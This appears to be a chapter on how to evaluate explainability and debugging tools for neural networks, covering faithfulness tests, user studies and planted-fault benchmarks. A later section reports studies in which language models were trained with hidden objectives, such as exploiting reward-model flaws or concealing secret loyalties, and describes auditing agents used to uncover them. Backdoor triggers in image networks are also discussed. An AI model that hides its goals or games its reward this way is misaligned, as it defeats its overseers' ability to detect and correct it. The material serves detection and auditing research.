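Another way to deal with strange images is to train a new network on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) called this "remove and retrain", or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The researcher makes a heatmap for every training and test image, then replaces a fixed share of each image's pixels, starting with the highest-scoring, with the average colour. She trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the better the heatmaps score, because they must have marked pixels that carried information the network needed.

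Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters by removing 90% of the pixels at random. Accuracy on a large set of photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with it. Most of the drop without retraining therefore happened because the altered images were unfamiliar to the model, not because they had lost information.

They also built a dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information, and tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless inputs at the top. Removing inputs in that order without retraining the model soon lowered accuracy, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless inputs were gone, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad. In the same test on real photographs, many popular methods did no better than a random choice of pixels.

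The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of 18 methods, five levels of removal and three datasets, for a total of 1,350 networks. Almost no one could do the same with a large language model.

A more basic problem is that the retrained network is not the one the heatmaps explain. Suppose an X-ray network relies on a scanner tag, and a heatmap correctly marks it. The portable scanner also makes its films slightly darker. After the researcher removes the tags and retrains, the new network can recognise the scanner from the darkness, so its accuracy barely changes. The heatmap gets a poor score although it was right about the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can hide an effect this way. They suggest removing pixels in stages and looking for where accuracy drops sharply, but that won't help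 if the original network didn't use the darkness and so the heatmap never marks it.

When accuracy does fall, Hooker and colleagues think the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; new version presented at an ICML workshop in 2026) gives reasons to doubt this too. Song, Cha and Seo blurred finished heatmaps. Blurring can't add information about a network, since the blurring software has access only to the heatmap. Yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another kind of smoothing improved it in 74. A later variant of the test, called ROAD, had the same weakness.

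The likely reason is that blurred heatmaps mark pixels in solid patches. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph in a dataset, choosing the pixels without using any network. The retrained network was right 71% of the time when they removed scattered pixels, because the remaining pixels showed roughly what was missing, but only 28% of the time when they removed a single rectangle of the same total area. So a heatmap can score well by marking patches, even if those patches have nothing to do with how the original network works.

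Song and colleagues also prove that a heatmap's score can improve even as the heatmap loses all its information about the model. A simplified version of their argument uses data with two inputs, each the result of a coin toss, where the correct label always equals the first. Suppose a badly trained model relies on the second input. A faithful explanation marks the second input, but a model retrained without that input can still be right every time by using the first. An unfaithful explanation that always marks the first input scores much better, because a model retrained without that input can only guess. The test therefore measures which input is informative in the data, but a developer looking for a fault needs to know which input her model uses, and the two often differ when a model is faulty.

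### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) altered the network rather than the images. They made heatmaps for a trained network, then replaced its weights (the numbers set by training) with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until all the weights were random. As they went, they made new heatmaps and measured how similar these were to the originals. In a separate test, they trained a network on data with shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network.

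In the four-input model, for example, an explanation that lists the weights gives 3, 2, 0 and 1. If random numbers replace the weights, the explanation has to change. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on what the model learned, so it can't help anyone debug the model.

In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the heatmaps from guided backpropagation and a method derived from it barely changed, however much of the network the researchers randomised. These heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. A traced outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", which is one reason people's approval is weak evidence of faithfulness. Two other methods passed the test, including the basic gradient heatmap, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel.

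Some results depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. With integrated gradients, another popular method, the bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. But the positive and negative scores were thoroughly scrambled, so the heatmaps had almost no similarity when the researchers took the sign into account. A developer who looked only at the picture could easily have missed the change.

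Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using this test to rank methods. Samek, a co-author, later wrote the position paper with Biecek. They noticed that guided backpropagation, which does badly on the randomisation test, beat several gradient methods on a test that covers parts of the image. They then identified two problems with the randomisation test.

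Noisy heatmaps have an unfair advantage. Two heatmaps of pure random noise look nothing alike, so a method that produces them gets an excellent score for change, even though they contain no information about either network. Methods whose heatmaps are partly noise benefit in the same way.

The other problem is that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of an image network, its heatmaps still showed the surface of a lake and an area of grass as irrelevant. This was correct, because the lower layers still had their trained weights and hardly responded to the lake, so the layers above could not depend on it. Some networks also have connections that bypass individual layers, and randomising one of those layers left the scores for the 1,000 possible classes strongly related to the original ones. A faithful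 heatmap should stay partly the same in such cases, and a method whose heatmaps change more may be less faithful.

Binder and colleagues don't dispute that a good explanation should depend on what the network has learned. The most useful result is therefore an identical heatmap for a trained network and a completely random one, because a developer can then reject the method for debugging. Exactly how much the heatmap changes is a poor basis for choosing between methods that pass.

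The test is still standard. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation measures, lists it as a measure of fidelity and notes that it suits any type of explanation for which researchers can calculate similarity. It is therefore an easy first check for newer developer tools as well as for heatmaps.

### Building data with a known answer

Researchers can also create data in which they know what determines the correct label. They might add a small square to half of a set of noisy images, train a network to detect the square, and check whether a heatmap marks it. Suppose the square covers 50 pixels and the heatmap marks 40, of which 30 are in the square. Then 75% of the marked pixels are correct, 60% of the square is marked, and the overlap is 50% of the combined area. All three scores are common, so results from different papers can be compared only if they use the same one.

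This differs from measuring overlap with a region a doctor has outlined, because the outline shows where a person would look. Basu and Chakraborty found practically no correlation between how well explanations matched the words people marked and how well those explanations did against random selections. With about 400 examples for each of three models, they could have missed a weak correlation but probably not a moderate one.

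However, the known answer describes only the data. The researcher assumes that a network with high accuracy must have learned to use the square. If her software accidentally made the images with squares a little brighter, the network could reach 99% accuracy by measuring brightness. A faithful heatmap would then mark the background and score near zero. Baer and colleagues note this weakness and cite earlier criticism that a fixed answer makes the test insensitive to the model being explained.

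One solution is to write the model by hand, so that researchers know what it relies on. For example, 3a + 2b + 0c + 1d uses a, b and d but ignores c. But a method that works on a hand-written formula may not work on a network with billions of weights, which is the kind of model developers need help with. Researchers can also train a network to have a particular flaw and confirm that it does. This tests debugging tools more realistically.

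Checking explanations against known answers can reveal errors that other scores miss. Some methods explain a complex model by building a simpler one that imitates it, and researchers often score them by how closely the two models' predictions agree. Stefanowski describes experiments by Guidotti in which this agreement was a poor guide to whether the explanation was right. Rule-based methods left out some relevant inputs as the number of inputs grew, and methods that gave importance scores overlooked relevant inputs or weighted them wrongly. Stefanowski adds that researchers can't run such checks as widely as they should because too few good datasets have precisely marked answers.

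### Do more faithful explanations help people?

Baer and colleagues summarise several studies that compare explanation methods' computed scores with how well people perform when shown the explanations. Colin and colleagues (2022) had people learn from heatmaps of images and then predict a model's output. They found no clear link between faithfulness scores and people's performance, and on some datasets people did worse with the more faithful explanations. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found no relationship between computed scores and how well people classified images together with an AI.

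These results don't show that faithfulness is unimportant. The heatmaps also differed in appearance and complexity, and often differed little in faithfulness. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants could often recognise what was in the picture without the heatmap. The scores may also measure faithfulness poorly. If a method's deletion score depends heavily on the replacement, it will correlate poorly with human performance even when true faithfulness matters a great deal.

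Baer and colleagues therefore controlled faithfulness directly, in the experiment whose main result appeared earlier. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and showed them curves that a simulated AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve had either a peak or a valley at a random position, and its class depended only on which of the two it had. The rest of the curve rose and fell by similar amounts, so the peak or valley was hard to spot without help. A heatmap marked its position. To make the heatmap less faithful, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped less with the peak or valley, without otherwise changing its appearance.

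Participants practised on 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted the answer for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would average 50% correct.

| Overlap | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the rule correctly | Reported a technical background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 16 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 19 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 18 |
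| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 13 |

Accuracy was clearly lower with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. At 85%, the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy at 55% was only 1.9 points lower than at 70%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 10 points or more between those two levels.

The averages don't show how unevenly participants performed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 answers right, while many others did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less faithful heatmaps thus reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. At 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the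 AI worked, although the group's predictions were close to guesses.

The experiment can't show that developers would do no better. Going by the figures for the four groups, 66 of the 200 participants reported a technical background, although the total row of the published table swaps the two columns and gives 134. A technical background isn't the same as experience of debugging neural networks, and each group had only 13 to 19 such people, so a separate comparison could detect only large differences. A developer could also do things that participants couldn't, such as altering a curve and running the model again. She would normally know something about her data too, whereas Baer and colleagues chose an abstract task so that prior knowledge wouldn't help.

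The heatmaps in the experiment's 100% group were correct by construction, yet more than half of the people who saw them still couldn't predict the AI reliably. Developers might do better, but a toolmaker who claims this needs evidence from developers, because the faithfulness score is the same whoever reads the heatmap. The toolmaker also can't assume that raising a score from 85% to 100% will make a noticeable difference to users, which would be worth checking before spending a year on the improvement.

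The results also give some support to the case for faithfulness. Only the group shown fully correct heatmaps averaged clearly above chance during practice, and few people shown heatmaps with 70% overlap or less described the rule correctly. But every participant saw a heatmap, so we can't tell whether the poor ones misled people or just failed to help.

### What a faithfulness test can support

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary for most explanations but not sufficient, because an explanation can be correct and still too coarse to be informative, like the mole heatmaps described earlier.

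Good results on these tests support a claim about the explanation. For example, an author might write that, on a particular network, the words her method marks preserve the prediction better than 80% of random selections do, whether she deletes or replaces the other words. Readers can check every part of that claim without recruiting participants. The results don't show that her method helps developers understand or repair their models, because no developers took part in the test.

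If a paper claims only faithfulness, its reviewers can ask for better tests than a user study. They can ask whether the ranking holds under a different replacement, whether the method beats random choices, and whether its output changes when the network's weights are randomized. These checks would have exposed most of the failures in this section, and they usually take some computing time instead of weeks of recruitment.

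If a test is sound, a bad result can be more informative about usefulness than a good one. A low deletion score may be caused by the values that replaced the deleted inputs rather than by a flaw in the explanation. But if a heatmap is the same for a trained network and a random one, even a skilled developer can't use it to find out what the trained network has learned, so there is no reason to have engineers test it.

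## Tests by task: does the tool help find or fix a known fault?

An explanation can match the model perfectly and still not help anyone repair it. A task-based test directly measures whether the tool helps. A researcher introduces a known fault into a model, has someone use the tool to find or fix it, and compares the result with the best that people or programs can do without the tool. Because she chose the fault, she can score the result without relying on anyone's opinion of the explanations.

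Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, describe what they consider the standard experiment, in which everyone does the same task but a randomly chosen group does it without the explanation. If the groups don't differ significantly, Davis and colleagues would reject the claim that the explanation is useful, which is too strict when the groups are small. They also recommend measuring how well people and the model each do alone. An explanation may help people who work with a model, but if the model does even better alone, it makes sense to automate the task.

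Their debugging examples show how to get a correct answer to score against. In one, researchers study a model's mistakes, record the reason for each (such as an object blocking the view), and check that they agree on the reasons. Participants then try to name the reason, with or without an explanation. In another, participants judge whether more training data would improve the model, and the researchers can check the answer by training it on more data.

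Biecek and Samek expect developers to need several methods, so the benchmarks they call for wouldn't pick a single best one. The two works they cite when they complain about publication already contain tests of this kind, in which software does most of what a developer would do.

### Finding a misleading cue

The tool in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* starts with a heatmap for every training image in a class and groups similar heatmaps. It then calculates a separability score for the class, which is high when the groups are compact and far apart. A high score suggests that the network recognises some images in the class in an unusual way, so a developer looks at the highest-scoring classes first.

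Anders and colleagues applied this to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The photographs in one group of garbage trucks all had the same watermark. In a group of stoles (a kind of shawl), the heatmaps marked the heads of the mannequins wearing them. Another group consisted of nearly identical pictures of a laptop lid. To check the ranking, the team looked for misleading cues in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring and 63 random ones. A very high score was a good sign of a cue, but a low score didn't rule one out. The team decided what counted as a cue, so this check measures how well the software's scores match its inventors' own judgment.

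Anders and colleagues conclude that the final decision still takes human judgment. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct of 32 groups contained good pictures of swimming trunks, but the third most distinct contained bare male torsos, which shouldn't identify the class. A developer has to interpret the groups, and the team didn't test whether developers outside it could do so.

The team also didn't compare the tool with the simplest alternative, which is to group the photographs themselves and ignore the heatmaps. Anders and colleagues argue that studying the data directly wouldn't show which features the network uses. That argument is convincing for the mannequin heads, but less so for a set of nearly identical laptop photographs, which any program that looks for duplicates might find.

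They also tested the tool on planted cues. For each digit from 0 to 9, they coloured 20% of the handwritten images of that digit and trained a separate network. They then coloured all the test images, so that a network that relied on colour would misread them. The separability score was high for six digits, and for five of these the network's accuracy on coloured images was below 30%. But the tool missed the fault in the network trained with coloured 8s, which also tended to mistake other coloured digits for 8s but had a score close to zero.

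A later test scored detection image by image. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) proposes splitting a heatmap into parts that correspond to different features. One part responded to a Chinese-character watermark on ImageNet's pictures of cartons. That part distinguished affected from unaffected images with an AUROC of 0.909, which means it ranks a random affected image above a random unaffected one about 91% of the time (50% would be chance). But the researchers had first identified which part corresponded to the watermark, and a developer who had never noticed the watermark would have to do that unaided.

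### Removing the cue and measuring the result

Anders and colleagues remove a cue in two ways. They can add it to images of other classes and continue training, so that it no longer helps the network tell the classes apart. They can also, without further training, estimate which direction in the network's internal activity represents the cue and insert a step that holds the activity constant in that direction.

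Ordinary test accuracy is a poor measure of success here because the test images usually contain the same cue as the training images. A network that stops using the cue may score lower even though it has improved. Anders and colleagues therefore also test the network with the cue added to every test image. A network that ignores the cue should do about equally well with and without it.

They compared each retrained network with one that had the same amount of extra training on unaltered images, because extra training alone can change a network. On 100 ImageNet classes, the correction clearly helped with the watermark on cartons and the cutting pattern on jigsaw puzzles. When every image had the jigsaw pattern, the baseline network's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected network was still right about half the time. The gain was slight for the mannequin heads, and there was hardly any for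 the watermark on garbage trucks, because adding that watermark barely affected either network. A striking group of heatmaps is therefore a reason to test a cue, but the cue may turn out to hardly matter.

The medical example needs more caution. In a collection of skin photographs, colourful band-aids appear only beside moles of one benign class, so a network could call a cancer harmless because of a nearby band-aid. Anders and colleagues estimated the direction representing the band-aid at one of the network's layers and added it to the activity for every image. This lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.30, and suppressing the direction brought it back to 0.96.

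The apparent fix suppressed the same estimated direction that had been used to cause the damage, so it would have worked whatever that direction represented. Anders and colleagues recognised this and used heatmaps to check that the direction corresponded to band-aids. The match looked good at a deeper layer, but at the layer used here the heatmaps also highlighted part of the mole. They also say that suppressing a cue won't make a network better on new data, because the network doesn't learn other features.

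The result was less clear for a network that predicted people's gender from photographs. It relied partly on shirt collars, which were common among the men in the data. Adding the estimated collar direction lowered the average probability of "female" from 0.49 to 0.06, and the correction raised it to 0.60, well above the original value. The direction probably included other features that men with collars shared, such as uncovered ears.

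### What Pahde and colleagues changed

Pahde and colleagues aimed to estimate such directions more accurately. The usual approach trains a simple classifier to distinguish the internal activity for images with and without a band-aid, then uses the classifier's weights as the direction. Those weights separate the two groups well, but they can differ from the change that a band-aid causes in the activity.

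Suppose a band-aid raises the activity of unit A by 1 and doesn't affect unit B, while red skin raises both units equally. To detect band-aids, a classifier should subtract B from A to cancel out the redness. This gives B a weight of −1 and A a weight of 1, even though band-aids don't affect B. Pahde and colleagues instead subtract the average activity without a band-aid from the average activity with one. Redness is equally common in both groups in this example, so the result is 1 for A and 0 for B, which matches the band-aid's actual effect.

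They tested this on planted cues, adding a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin collection and brightening 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of a collection for estimating bone age. They also used real band-aids as a cue. To correct a network, they trained it further with a penalty for letting the cue's direction influence the output. They tested three networks, including ResNet-18.

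| Cue | Test images | No correction | Classifier's direction (logistic regression) | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Without the cue | 76% | 73% | 75% |
| Brightness | Cue in every image | 48% | 74% | 67% |
| Timestamp | Without the cue | 84% | 83% | 76% |
| Timestamp | Cue in every image | 54% | 60% | 73% |
| Band-aid | Without the cue | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| Band-aid | Cue in every image | 79% | 79% | 79% |

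For brightness, the older method did better on this network. Pahde and colleagues acknowledge this exception and suggest that other useful signals may be related to brightness. For the timestamp, the new method was 13 percentage points more accurate than the older one on stamped images but 7 points less accurate on clean ones, so it would be more accurate overall only if more than about 35% of images had timestamps. For the band-aid, the two methods performed almost equally because this network hardly relied on band-aids to begin with.

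These experiments are good evidence about repair, and a study with engineers would add little to the figures in the table. But the researchers specified for the software which images contained the cue, so the experiments don't show whether a developer who didn't already know about the timestamps would have found them.

### Planted faults and the people who look for them

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help find a known fault, not whether they help fix it. They planted the fault by training a network to tell birds from dogs on images in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on pictures of the backgrounds alone, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on them. Most of the 15 heatmap methods they tried gave weight to the background, as a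 faithful heatmap should.

The heatmaps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers gave 10% of the training images wrong labels. For each mislabeled image, they compared the heatmap from a network trained on the wrong label with the heatmap from one trained on the right label. The two heatmaps looked alike for every method, with similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. A tool that reveals one kind of fault may be no use for another, so a benchmark with only one kind of fault can't support a general claim about debugging.

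Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal-recognition models. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and one of three types of heatmap. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
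| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The figures are median ratings. Participants rejected the model trained with wrong labels most firmly, but mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong, so this result is little evidence that the heatmaps helped. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the model that relied on backgrounds didn't highlight what they had expected, but some of them still recommended the model. A computed score doesn't measure whether people notice something odd in a heatmap or whether they then reject the model. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show how much the heatmaps helped or hindered.

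Someone who knows about the sky and bamboo cues also knows where to look. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), by Adebayo and three co-authors, examines the harder case in which the user doesn't know what the misleading cue is. Explanations had often worked for cues people already suspected, including the laterality markers that DeGrave and colleagues found, but they worked poorly for unexpected ones, especially those that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some heatmaps also seemed to show that a model relied on a cue when it didn't, so a developer could waste days repairing a sound model.

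*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) turned the search for planted faults into a benchmark. The team implanted 12 triggers in an image network. Each trigger was a feature, such as a small patch or a visual style, that made the network give a particular wrong answer. The team first tested 16 feature-attribution tools on images that contained the trigger, which a real developer wouldn't have, and the tools still often failed to point to it. The team also tested seven tools that generate images from scratch to show what the network responds to. People looked at these images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so they had a one in eight chance of guessing correctly. The best of these tools did much better than chance, but none reliably revealed every trigger.

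### More faults found, but no better verdicts

Most of these tests count how many faults a tool reveals. They also need to include models without faults, because a tool that made developers suspicious of everything would lead them to flag every fault.

In a hypothetical test, an auditor uses a new tool to examine 40 models, 20 of which have a planted fault. A comparable auditor examines them using ordinary methods.

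| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged (of 20) | 14 | 11 |
| Sound models flagged (of 20) | 6 | 2 |
| Correct verdicts (of 40) | 28 (70%) | 29 (72.5%) |

The tool's inventors could truthfully report that it raised the detection rate from 55% to 70%, and a critic that it made verdicts slightly less accurate. With one auditor in each group, either difference could be due to chance, but suppose a much larger study gave the same percentages.

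The tool prevents three missed faults and causes four false alarms, so it is worth using if missing a fault is more than one and a third times as bad as raising a false alarm. For a model that diagnoses patients, missing a fault is probably much worse than that.

The tool's value also depends on how common faults are. Half of the models in the example are faulty, which suits an experiment but is a much higher share than a company would normally expect. Out of 2,000 models with 100 faulty ones, the same rates would give 70 faults found and 570 false alarms with the tool, and 55 faults found and 190 false alarms without it. Each extra fault found would therefore bring about 25 extra false alarms. If checking a false alarm takes ten minutes, the tool may be worth using, but if it takes a week, the company would do better to spend the time on something else.

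The auditor without the tool could also find more faults by lowering her standards. If she also flagged a random third of the 27 models she had passed, she would expect to catch three more faulty models and wrongly flag six more sound ones, for totals of 14 and 8. The auditor with the tool caught 14 faulty models and wrongly flagged 6 sound ones. So most of the apparent gain in detection could come from a greater readiness to flag models, and the tool's contribution might be only two fewer false alarms. If both auditors rated their suspicion of each model instead of only giving a verdict, the researcher could compare them at the same level of caution.

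### Hidden objectives in language models

The image experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since many current debugging tools are for language models. A language model's faults are also harder to define than a reliance on blue skies. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted an unwanted goal in a language model. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as people would. The researchers taught the language model a list of 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that the training had not rewarded.

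Four teams who knew nothing about the model's hidden objective looked for anything concerning in the model. Three found the objective, and all three had access to the model's internals and training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and failed to find the objective.

This audit is closer to real auditing than choosing from eight options, because the teams had to work out what kind of fault to look for. It is a weak test of explainability tools, because the successful teams used sparse autoencoders but also searched the training data and tried prompts meant to expose the fault. Nobody repeated the audit without the autoencoders. The result shows that such an audit can succeed, but it only suggests that access matters, because there were just four teams and they differed in skill as well as access.

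Later work replaced the teams with AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools and choose their own next steps. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, gave an agent the same model to investigate. The agent could talk to the model and look at entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. It found the hidden objective in 13% of its investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

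*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a proper comparison of tools. The researchers trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. The models don't disclose the behaviour when asked. The researchers then compared how often an agent identified the behaviour using different sets of tools. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only exchange messages with the model, particularly those that use another language model to write many varied prompts.

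The same study found that some tools worked well when the researchers tested their output separately but didn't make the agent more successful. The agent may have failed to recognise the answer in the output, or it may have used the tool at the wrong moment. Human users could fail in both ways too, so the result casts doubt on validating a tool from its output alone, even though no person took part in the experiment.

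### Steering and the importance of simple baselines

Some tools are meant to change a model's behaviour as well as reveal it. A developer who finds a dictionary entry for flattery might suppress it to make the model less flattering, which is called steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. For each of 500 concepts, a method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers while still following instructions and writing fluently. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 2.

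Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, while sparse autoencoders scored less than 0.2. Sparse autoencoders were also worse at recognising whether a text contained a concept, with an average AUROC of about 0.70, compared with about 0.94 for subtracting the average activity without the concept from the average activity with it. Pahde and colleagues use the same calculation for image networks.

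Moshkovitz and colleagues cite these results as a sign that explainability research doesn't connect explanations to the changes developers want to make. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the difference of averages needs labelled examples of the concept and a sparse autoencoder doesn't. A developer who doesn't know which concepts matter can't write a prompt for them or collect examples. AxBench is therefore strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders to control a concept a developer can already name, but weaker evidence against using them to discover concepts.

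The low steering scores may also have come partly from choosing the wrong entries. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, point out that an entry that is active when a concept appears in the input doesn't necessarily affect the output. Choosing entries by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. A benchmark score always measures a tool together with the way it is used, so a better procedure can change the score without any change to the tool.

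Prompting takes a minute and requires no knowledge of the model's internals. A study that compared sparse autoencoders only with other ways of altering internal activity wouldn't have shown that all of them did worse than prompting.

### When the user is a program

Chen and Talwalkar's method of screening explanations for fraud analysts comes from *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022). The method is to train a program to do the user's task from the explanations. To test a heatmap tool for debugging this way, a researcher might train 1,000 small networks, plant a fault in half of them, and make heatmaps for all of them. She then trains the program on 800 sets of heatmaps, labelled "faulty" or "sound", and has it judge the other 200. If it is right 90% of the time, the heatmaps contain information about the fault. Chen, Johnson and colleagues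 tested the method on forward simulation, counterfactual reasoning and debugging, and found that the program's results could identify which explanations would help people.

A program that learns from 800 examples may succeed by using tiny regularities that no developer would see, so its success doesn't show that a developer would succeed. Its failure isn't conclusive either, because a developer has knowledge that the program lacks. For example, DeGrave and colleagues could tell that a letter in the corner of an X-ray isn't a symptom without studying hundreds of labelled heatmaps.

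Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, Moshkovitz and colleagues would accept automated scores in place of human evaluation only after validating them with people, and they want that validation for each specific task. Once a score was validated for a task, researchers wouldn't need to collect human evidence again for every new tool.

Companies can use AI agents to audit models, so an agent can be a tool's intended user as well as a stand-in for one. In that case, testing the tool with that agent is the closest equivalent of an expert user study, and engineers would be the wrong test subjects. The researcher can also run the agent hundreds of times, with and without the tool, which mostly solves the problem of small samples. But 500 runs of one agent are more like 500 attempts by one engineer than one attempt each by 500 engineers. The result is precise for that agent, but another agent, or next year's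 version of the same one, might use the tool quite differently.

A study with people would still be useful, because somebody usually has to decide what to do with the agent's report, and the agent's success rate doesn't show whether that person can tell when a report is wrong. Suppose an agent examines 40 models and reports that 20 are faulty, and 14 of the reports are right. An engineer who can tell from the agent's evidence which reports are right will repair only those 14 models, while one who finds all 20 reports equally convincing will also make unnecessary changes to six sound models. The study should therefore test engineers on the agent's report rather than the tool's raw output, because the report is now the explanation they need to understand.

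People may also be needed to judge whether a discovery matters, as with the bare torsos in pictures of swimming trunks. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* shows one way to divide the work. Graduate students only marked the unwanted concepts, and software could do the rest. In a test of this kind, a researcher could also have an agent mark the concepts, then compare the retrained models to see whether the students' judgment improved the results enough to justify their effort.

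### Are planted faults too easy?

A tool that finds planted faults may still miss those that arise naturally. For example, Anders and colleagues used a small grey patch to make two versions of a standard collection of small images. In one, they put the patch on 10% of all images and relabelled those images "airplane". This is a backdoor, the kind of fault an attacker might plant. In the other, they put the patch on 25% of the airplane images and left the labels unchanged, which is how a misleading cue usually arises by accident.

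They then used an existing method that looks for images that cause unusual activity inside the network. It identified the images with the backdoor perfectly (AUROC 1.0), but its AUROC for the patch on real airplanes was barely above 0.5, about the same as guessing. Anders and colleagues explain that the network had to rely heavily on the patch to call a relabelled frog an airplane, because nothing else in the image supported that label. A real airplane has other features the network can use, such as wings. On a benchmark made only of backdoors, this method would have scored perfectly, and developers would have learned almost nothing about how useful it is for ordinary faults.

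The results from Pahde and colleagues show a similar gap. Adding the planted timestamp to every test image reduced the uncorrected ResNet-18's accuracy by 30 percentage points, while adding real band-aids reduced it by 5, so there was more to find and repair in the planted case.

Researchers can reduce this problem by planting weaker faults and planting the same fault in several ways. In AuditBench, the agent's success rate varied greatly with the method used to train the hidden behaviour into the model. Researchers should also confirm that the model learned the fault, since two of the networks trained on coloured digits had barely learned to use the colour. The best evidence would come from faults that nobody planted, which developers found by other means and kept secret from the people testing the tool. But such faults are scarce, and nobody can be sure that a supposedly sound model doesn't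 have one too.

The other danger is that toolmakers adjust their tools to the benchmark. If all 12 triggers in a benchmark are public, a team can keep changing its settings until the tool reveals 11 of them, and still not know how it would do on a new one. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since most software is improved by keeping whatever works best. AI agents add a further risk, because an agent's training data may have included descriptions of the benchmark, allowing it to recognise the hidden behaviour without the tool.

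Keeping some faults secret until the final test deals with much of this. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues kept everything secret from their teams, but after publication, anyone who investigates the model can look up the answer. A lasting benchmark therefore needs a steady supply of new faults, preferably from people who don't build the tools.

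## Proposals for matching the evidence to the claim

Planted faults, faithfulness tests and user studies support different claims, so no single standard suits every explainability method. Several groups have proposed that the evidence required should depend on what a paper claims, who will use the method, or which part of it is new. These proposals often lead to the same verdict, but they differ on some developer tools.

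### The claim decides the test

Doshi-Velez and Kim end their 2017 paper with a principle: "The claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." They take it from the rest of machine learning, where people who build a game-playing program test it against strong human players, while people who propose a general learning algorithm test it on many standard datasets. Readers would object to a paper about reliability that reported only accuracy. Similarly, researchers who design an explanation for a particular application should test it in that application, or with people doing a closely related task. Researchers who claim only to have improved a type of model by some formal definition of interpretability, such as having fewer rules, need only computed scores.

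The same principle applies to developer tools. Claiming only that heatmap software is faithful requires good faithfulness tests, while claiming that it helps engineers find faults faster requires testing it with engineers.

Authors can get around the principle that evidence should match the claim by making a narrow claim in the results and a broad one in the introduction. A paper might open with engineers struggling to debug a medical model, report only deletion scores, and end with the hope that the software will help. Reviewers therefore have to check the whole paper, including the title and the motivating example, and ask the authors to either support the broad claim or remove it. Most authors would remove it, since deleting two sentences is much easier than recruiting twenty engineers. If they all did, papers would overstate less, but we still wouldn't know which tools help.

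### A checklist that makes narrow claims harder

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for explainability papers that would demand more of authors. A paper should define precisely what it is trying to explain and to whom, make claims that an experiment could refute, and test faithfulness in a way that suits its aim. It should also describe a concrete real-world application and evaluate the method with people in its intended setting. They concede that perhaps no single paper meets all five criteria, but for each criterion they point to earlier papers that met it.

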